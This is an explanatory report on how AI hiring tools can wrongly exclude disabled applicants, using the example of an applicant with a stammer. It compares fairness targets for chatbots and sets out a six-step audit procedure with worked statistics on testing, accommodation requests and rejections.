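| Ignore disability | Everyone has 90 seconds, and here is the link | The recording stops before he finishes his answers |
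| Equalise selection rates | The same | The recording stops, and the employer later adjusts his score |
| Recognise a barrier | He can answer in writing or ask for more time, and the interview deadline is on hold until he has chosen | He completes an interview that measures what he knows |

The first reply is polite and consistent, but it doesn't address what the EEOC would treat as a request for reasonable accommodation, and the employer would probably be responsible for that failure.

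A model should still ignore disability in some tasks. If it is comparing two accurate résumés for a job answering emails and one mentions a stammer, the mention should make no difference. Training a model to do this would remove the kind of penalty that Wang, Shen and Thaler measured. But the model would be wrong to ignore the stammer in Kai's message, because there it affects whether the interview works.

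Equalising selection rates would help disabled applicants as a group, but it would not match what each person has lost, just as the average adjustment to Dana's and Eli's scores did not. Suppose the interrupted recording halves Kai's odds of selection, lowering his log-odds by 0.69. If the developer corrects for an average penalty of 0.066 on the same scale, Kai gets back about a tenth of his loss. To equalise the rates, the employer would also need to know who is disabled, and disclosure data are unreliable.

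To meet the third target, the chatbot needs information on which parts of the interview the employer can change. It doesn't need a diagnosis or an assessment of whether Kai can do the job. If it has no authority to make the changes, it should send the request to a named member of staff, pause the deadline and tell Kai when to expect an answer. It should also keep information about his stammer from the software that scores him. Even if the job involved telephone calls, the chatbot should refer him to a person who can assess his case rather than suggest that he withdraw.

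This target has drawbacks. A chatbot could promise changes that the employer then refuses, or respond to every mention of a disability with unwanted offers of help. Someone has to answer the requests it forwards. The target also depends on applicants speaking up, and *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) notes that many are reluctant to do so in AI interviews. The chatbot should therefore offer everyone the written format at the start.

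None of the hiring experiments above trained a model to recognise barriers, so there is no direct evidence that doing so would reduce wrongful rejections. The argument for this training is that a model can fully meet the other two targets while Kai still gets an interview that cuts him off.

### Testing whether a difference matters

The usual bias test changes one fact about a person and treats any change in the output as bias. It would count the best reply to Kai as a fault, because a good chatbot should answer differently when he mentions his stammer. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups alike.

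They proposed two measures of whether a model treats groups differently when it should. The first is the share of cases calling for different treatment that the model recognises. The second is roughly the share of the model's different treatment that is justified. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 100 conversations in which a disability creates a barrier and 100 in which it makes no difference. The chatbot offers a suitable change in 90 of the first set and an unnecessary one in 30 of the second. It scores 0.90 on the first measure and 90 ÷ 120, or 0.75, on the second. A chatbot that ignored disability would score zero on the first measure.

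In tests of ten models from 2024, two that were nearly perfect on standard fairness benchmarks rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising relevant differences. Telling them to pay more attention to differences helped with that, but they then treated people differently without justification more often. A developer can't solve Kai's problem by adding a general sentence about fairness to the chatbot's instructions.

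Asking for two separate judgments may work better. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, first judge whether a difference between groups mattered in the situation and then answer the question. Models recognized relevant differences best with this method in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. Zhang and colleagues think models can often recognize that a difference matters but default to equal treatment as a shortcut. However, correcting a model's first judgment did not always improve its final answer.

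Kai's case would require judging first whether anything in the interview depends on fluent speech, and then what to do about it. Neither study tested this. Their questions concern matters such as which stereotypes are more harmful and when affirmative action is appropriate, so the studies support the method only indirectly.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's 2023 principles for training its Claude models, which Colwell reproduces in *What Are The Principles Upon Which The Constitution Of Anthropic’s Claude*, favor the response that is least racist and sexist and least discriminatory on a list of other grounds. The list includes language, religion and property but not disability, which would have to come under "other status".

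Anthropic also had about 1,000 Americans help draft an alternative to its own set of principles, and published a comparison of the two sets (Anthropic, 2023). The public's set added a principle favouring responses that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's set showed less bias across nine social dimensions, including disability, than one trained on Anthropic's. The two sets differed in many other ways, so the disability principle may not be the reason.

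The current approach relies more on general duties. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude not to facilitate illegal discrimination against users, even if the business deploying it instructs otherwise. It also tells Claude to let users know what it can't help with so they can seek help elsewhere. In Kai's case, these rules would at least require the chatbot to tell him honestly that it cannot change the time limit. They don't state that his message is a request the employer must answer, or that the chatbot should forward it.

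Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should treat similar cases similarly and not discriminate by protected traits without a legitimate reason. A model could apply this by giving Kai the same 90 seconds as everyone else, or it could treat his case as different because the time limit affects him differently. Developers could settle the question by including an example like Kai's in their published principles and training data, but the employer would still have to assign someone to receive his request from the chatbot.

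## How to audit a system for wrongful exclusion of individuals

A developer's published principles can't show whether an employer's hiring process will wrongly reject Kai, the applicant with a stammer. To find out, an auditor has to examine what the process demands of applicants, watch disabled people go through it, and check what happens to those who ask for a change. An audit of this kind has six steps:

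1. List what the job requires.
2. List what the hiring process demands of an applicant's body, mind and work history.
3. Compare the lists to find demands that the job doesn't make.
4. Test the process with disabled people and with matched simulated applications.
5. Test the route to an accommodation, from the first notice to the decision.
6. Follow up rejections and appeals.

Suppose Kai's employer receives 2,000 applications for jobs answering customers' emails. Its chatbot first asks ten questions and allows 60 seconds for each typed answer. It rejects anyone who runs out of time more than twice or reports an employment gap of over six months. Everyone else gets a link, valid for two days, to a recorded video interview that allows 90 seconds per answer. One company's software transcribes the answers and another's scores the transcripts. The employer rejects anyone who scores below 60 out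 of 100.

These settings are realistic. Sheard (2025) interviewed Australian recruiters, careers consultants and AI developers for *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*. One recruiter allowed 30 seconds for warm-up questions in video interviews and two minutes for questions about behaviour. Candidates normally had one to three days to complete an assessment.

### Comparing the job with the tool

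A job advertisement is a poor source for the first list because it may list "excellent communication skills" whatever the job involves. The auditor learns more by watching people work. Each requirement should describe a result and leave the method open. In this job, employees must understand customers' written questions, find the answers in the company's records, write clear replies and finish about 40 emails a day. *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools* (2020), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, recommends that employers identify the skills each function requires and assess only those.

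For the second list, the auditor goes through the process as an applicant would and notes every time limit, every required action and every rule for rejection. Some demands don't appear on the screen. As the Center for Democracy & Technology points out, a color-blind person will notice that a test uses colored dots, but an autistic person may not expect software to score eye contact. The auditor needs the vendor's help to find such demands. The EEOC suggests asking vendors which alternative formats they offer and whether they have checked for correlations between the traits they measure and particular disabilities.

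| What the process demands | Does the job require it? | Who might be excluded | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions on a screen | Yes, but a screen reader would do | Blind people | Make the chatbot work with screen readers |
| Typing each answer within 60 seconds | No, only about 40 emails a day | People with limited use of their hands | Allow more time or dictation |
| No employment gap over six months | No | People who stopped work for treatment | Remove the rule |
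| Finishing a spoken answer in 90 seconds | No | People who stammer | Accept written answers |
| Speech that software can transcribe | No | Some deaf people, people with dysarthria | Accept written answers |
| Looking into a camera | No | Blind people, some autistic people | Accept audio or written answers |

The last demand can be absurd. The Institute for Human Rights and Business gives the example of an employer who insists that a graduate with sight loss look directly into a camera she cannot see.

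The map describes what people may be unable to do and leaves out diagnoses, so its row on typing covers people with arthritis or cerebral palsy without requiring the employer to know which condition anyone has. Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process*, propose modelling disability this way, by asking which limitations to consider, how much each matters for the assessment, and how to accommodate it. They warn that such a model can be too vague to be relevant or too rigid to allow for nuance. For example, an entry of "cannot type" would not accurately describe someone who types well for ten minutes and then has to stop because of pain.

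Even when a requirement is a real part of the job, the auditor has to ask whether a disabled person could meet it with an accommodation. Sheard describes a "quick-fire" test of typing accuracy and attention to detail for an administrative job. The test could not show how well someone would do the work with better screen contrast or without having to use a mouse.

### Testing with disabled people

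The employer can remove the gap rule immediately, but finding other barriers requires testing. Suppose it pays 20 testers, of whom six use screen readers, six have limited use of their hands and eight stammer. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a voluntary national standard, calls for disabled people or disability organizations to test a system before it goes into use, and to be paid fairly.

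All six screen-reader users run out of time. The chatbot shows a countdown, and their software keeps reading it aloud over the question. Nobody had put this on the map. A few testers are usually enough to find a barrier this common. If a barrier stops a share *p* of the people in a subgroup, the chance that at least one of *n* testers will meet it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Six testers have a 98 percent chance of finding a barrier that stops half the subgroup, but only a 47 percent chance of finding one that stops a tenth.

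For the interview, the eight testers who stammer answer one set of questions aloud and an equally difficult set in writing, in random order. Eight testers who don't stammer do the same, because written answers might score higher for everyone. The testers who stammer average 52 aloud and 70 in writing, a gain of 18 points. The comparison testers gain 3, from 66 to 69. The spoken format therefore lowers scores by about 15 points more for testers who stammer than for the comparison testers.

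Two of the eight people score about 20 aloud and 74 in writing, while the other six score about 6 points higher in writing and pass in both formats. The auditor should report all eight results, because a reader who saw only the average would think the interview causes a moderate problem for everyone, when it excludes two people.

The auditor can also submit simulated applications in matched pairs that differ in one feature. A pair that differs only in a 14-month gap would show whether the employer had removed its gap rule. Scoring software is less predictable, so the auditor needs many pairs. The auditor can also give the scoring software two transcripts of the same answer, one from the transcription software and one typed accurately by a person. Any consistent difference in score comes from the transcription errors.

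Experiments on bias in language models use the same design, but an auditor should want the chatbot's reply to change when a simulated applicant mentions a barrier, as Kai did.

Simulated applications are easy to run, but they test only for problems their designer has thought of. The Canadian standard warns against synthetic data that fails to reflect the variety of disabled people's experiences. A simulated applicant that sent typed answers straight to the chatbot would not have revealed the problem with the countdown.

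### What 60 successful trials show

Suppose the employer silences the countdown, and 60 more screen-reader users then complete the chatbot's questions without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

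Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 60 trials, the rule gives 3 ÷ 60, or 5 percent, and the exact answer is 4.9 percent.

The employer can therefore be fairly confident that the chatbot fails fewer than one in 20 screen-reader users. But if 200 of them apply each year, a failure rate just below that bound would still stop almost ten people, and the ADA protects each of them. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take 300 trials without a failure. If one of the 60 testers had failed, the bound would be about 7.7 percent. Finding out why she failed would help the employer more than recalculating the bound.

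The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Sixty attempts by one person provide little more evidence than one attempt. Even 60 people provide less evidence if they all use the same screen reader and browser, because a software fault will probably stop all of them or none. Testers recruited from a technology group may be more skilled than typical applicants.

Sixty successes by screen-reader users provide no evidence about people who stammer. Testing all six demands in the table this thoroughly would take 360 trials. Dropping a demand that the job doesn't make takes much less work. For example, if the employer removes the 60-second limit, nobody has to find out how many people it excludes.

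### Following requests and rejections

The accommodation route begins with the notice to applicants. Recruiters told Sheard that applicants could ask for adjustments but rarely did. A careers coach for disabled people said one reason is that employers ask about adjustments on the application form without describing the tests that will follow. The auditor should check whether the notice mentions the tests' time limits, recording and scoring.

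Test applicants then send requests to the chatbot, the vendor's help page and the employer. Some should simply say that they stammer and ask whether the time limit is fixed, as Kai did. The auditor records how long each reply takes, whether the interview deadline pauses, and whether recruiters give written answers equal consideration.

In the last step, the auditor examines appeals and a random sample of rejections. Suppose the chatbot rejects 600 of the 2,000 applicants and the interview software rejects another 300. The auditor invites 100 of these 900 people to reply to two sample emails. In practice some would decline, and they might differ from those who accept, but suppose all 100 agree. An experienced employee who hasn't seen their earlier results judges the replies.

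The auditor can summarize the results with five measures. One, the score change, comes from the paid testers, and the other four come from the employer's records of real applicants.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to an accommodation | Median time from request to usable format, with unanswered requests counted as still waiting | 5 days |
| Share of requests resolved | Requests that led to a usable format before the deadline ÷ all requests | 9 ÷ 24 = 38% |
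| Score change after accommodation | Gain of the testers who stammer − gain of the comparison testers | 18 − 3 = 15 points |
| Reversal rate on appeal | Rejections reversed ÷ appeals decided | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Rejections with no route to a person | Automated rejections that gave no contact able to change the result ÷ all automated rejections | 600 ÷ 900 = 67% |

The definitions matter because an employer could easily make the first two results look better. Of the 24 applicants who asked for a change, nine got a usable format within two days, nine got one later and six never got an answer. If the employer left those six out of the calculation, the median wait might fall to two and a half days. It could also claim to have resolved 18 of the 24 requests, or 75 percent, even though the interview link expired after two days and nine of those 18 answers came too late to help.

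The reversal rate is hard to interpret on its own. As with the Medicare denials, a high rate may mean only that people with strong cases appealed, and a low rate may mean that reviewers defer to the software.

Suppose eight of the 100 people in the random sample write replies good enough for the job. That suggests the process wrongly rejected about 72 of the 900, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 30 to 140, although only ten people appealed. The auditor then looks for the cause in each of the eight cases. Five people ran out of time with the chatbot, two had badly garbled transcripts, and the software misjudged one for no obvious reason. This reveals two likely barriers without the auditor asking anyone about a disability. Some of the five may just be slow typists, but the employer has no good reason to reject them either.

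After a successful appeal, other employers may also need the corrected score. According to the careers coach, many employers use the same vendor's personality test for graduate jobs and share an applicant's score for 12 months. One of his autistic clients had excellent grades but, the coach thought, had failed 23 tests. Correcting the score at one employer would not help such an applicant if the others kept using the old one.

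### Where group statistics still help

An auditor can use group statistics to find a problem that nobody has reported. Two recruiters in Sheard's study described high drop-out rates among candidates from non-English-speaking backgrounds, 50 percent for one assessment and 90 percent for a video interview. The recruiter with the 90 percent rate stopped using the video system. An employer can notice a high drop-out rate, or many people running out of time on one question, without knowing who is disabled. An auditor can't tell from these numbers why people left, but can use them to decide what to investigate.

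Statistics can also help check who asks for accommodation. In the example, 24 of the 2,000 applicants did, or 1.2 percent. About 11 percent of working-age Americans report at least one of the six difficulties in the federal survey, but many of them would have no trouble with this process, so an auditor can't tell from the comparison how many people needed a change and didn't ask.

The employer could learn more from an experiment that gives a random half of its applicants the old notice and the other half a full description of the process with a choice of formats. If 10 in 1,000 ask for another format under the old notice and 40 in 1,000 choose one under the new notice, many people who needed another format probably didn't ask for it under the old notice. Some of the extra 30 may just prefer writing, but the employer loses little by letting them write.

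The Center for Democracy & Technology suggests sending a percentage of all candidates through the alternative process, so that recruiters can't assume everyone in it is disabled. If the employer chooses these candidates at random, it can also compare their success with that of candidates in the standard process. A large gap would suggest that one process is harder or that recruiters value its results less.

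### Cost, privacy and missed barriers

The example uses 88 testers, including the comparison group and the 60 people in the later trials. Paying each of them $40 an hour for two hours would cost about $7,000. Reviewing 100 rejected applicants for half an hour each would take another 50 hours. A large employer can afford this, but a shop that hires three people a year can't.

It makes sense for the vendor to test the product with disabled people once, on behalf of all its customers. Each employer would still have to check its own settings and accommodation route, and should ask for the vendor's results. Two recruiters in Sheard's study asked their vendors whether the software disadvantaged people with accents, and received reassurance but no evidence.

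An employer that hires testers through disability organizations doesn't have to ask applicants about their disabilities. Records of requests and appeals still contain sensitive information, and according to the Canadian standard, disability data is often so distinctive that it can easily identify someone. The employer can publish the five measures without describing individual cases. But it may prefer to publish nothing, because the ruling on Workday's bias tests gives companies a reason to run audits through their lawyers.

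An audit can also miss a barrier that nobody thought of. If no tester has depression, for example, the problem with the questions about optimism may go unnoticed. A tester whose symptoms vary may complete an interview on a good day that she could not finish on a bad one. The Center for Democracy & Technology recommends letting applicants give anonymous feedback and publicizing the concerns they raise. Sampling rejections also helps, because auditors can start with people who were wrongly rejected and work back to the cause. Algorithms that search for badly treated subgroups can suggest further places to look, but only if the data describe the relevant people.

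### When several companies supply one process

In the example, the transcription company may report a low average error rate, and the scoring company may have tested its software on accurate transcripts. The employer chose the 90-second limit and the pass mark. Each decision could look reasonable, but nobody has tested what happens when a person who stammers runs out of time and the scoring software receives a garbled transcript of half an answer.

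Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, argue that components that seem unbiased separately can discriminate in combination, and that often no company can see the whole process. Even after someone finds the discrimination, the employer may be legally responsible for it but unable to change the vendor's model, while the vendor can't change the employer's settings.

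Auditors should test the system's components both separately and together. Companies should record which software version, settings and thresholds produced each decision, as well as any manual overrides. Contracts should specify who has to correct each kind of problem, how quickly and at whose expense. The EEOC recommends a similar agreement about accommodation, in which the vendor either forwards requests promptly to the employer or provides the accommodations itself. When an employer discovers bias, it should also reassess the applicants it has already rejected.

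Even if vendors refuse to reveal how their software works, paid testers can go through the whole hiring process, because they need only what an applicant sees. The employer might then learn that the interview fails people who stammer, but not which component causes the problem. The employer would still know enough to offer written answers while the companies investigate.

Software updates can quickly make an audit outdated. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend repeating audits at least quarterly and after vendors update their systems. Repeating every test with human testers that often would be expensive, but an employer could rerun its simulated applications after each update and bring back the testers when results change.

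### Published proposals and evidence from existing audits

The Center for Democracy & Technology comes closest to this procedure. It asks employers to examine how a tool could misrepresent an applicant's skills, instead of relying on statistical audits, and says that some tools may be too risky to use. But it doesn't define measures such as how long it takes to provide an accommodation, so employers that follow its advice could still be hard to compare.

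Buyl and colleagues are cautious about automating accommodation. Software can't easily adjust a decision for depression, for example, because depression affects people differently. Human intervention is costly and, in their view, not necessarily better. They see more promise in software that recommends accommodations to a recruiter, combined with audits for patterns of bias.

Canada's standard is stronger on remedies. An organization that follows it must:

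- let people choose an equivalent process, either without AI or with a person checking the AI's decision
- have neutral experts verify that a system is accessible and equitable before buying it
- keep a public registry of harms, contested decisions and reported barriers
- stop using a system that no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria until it has fixed the problem

Under this standard, Kai could choose to have a person make the decision without first showing that the software had misjudged him. The standard also says that a lack of quantifiable certainty is no reason to delay protecting disabled people from serious or irreversible harm, which is especially useful for groups too small for statistical analysis.

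The standard sets no numerical limits, such as a deadline for providing an alternative. It emphasizes processes and outcomes instead because disabled people's needs vary and the technology keeps changing. The standard requires organizations to report performance separately for disabled people, but an organization might try to satisfy this with a single figure for all disabled people, which could hide a severe barrier. Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce the standard.

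Experience in New York City suggests that employers may neglect even statistical audits, which demand much less of them than testing with disabled people would. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research finding that only 5 percent of employers had posted the reports that Local Law 144 requires, although some of the others may not have used tools the law covers. A separate analysis of 116 audits found missing demographic data and unclear methods.

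There is some evidence that having disabled people test hiring systems reveals problems. In *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), disabled workers completed digital hiring assessments and described their experiences. NBC DFW reports that the study found most of the assessments "were discriminatory and perpetuated biases". But the study does not show that audits reduce wrongful rejections, and employers may not remove the barriers an audit finds.

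A vendor could test whether the audit works by first auditing and repairing its assessment for a random half of its customers, then having reviewers reassess a random sample of rejected applicants from both halves. If the audit works, reviewers should find fewer people who could do the job among those the repaired version rejected.
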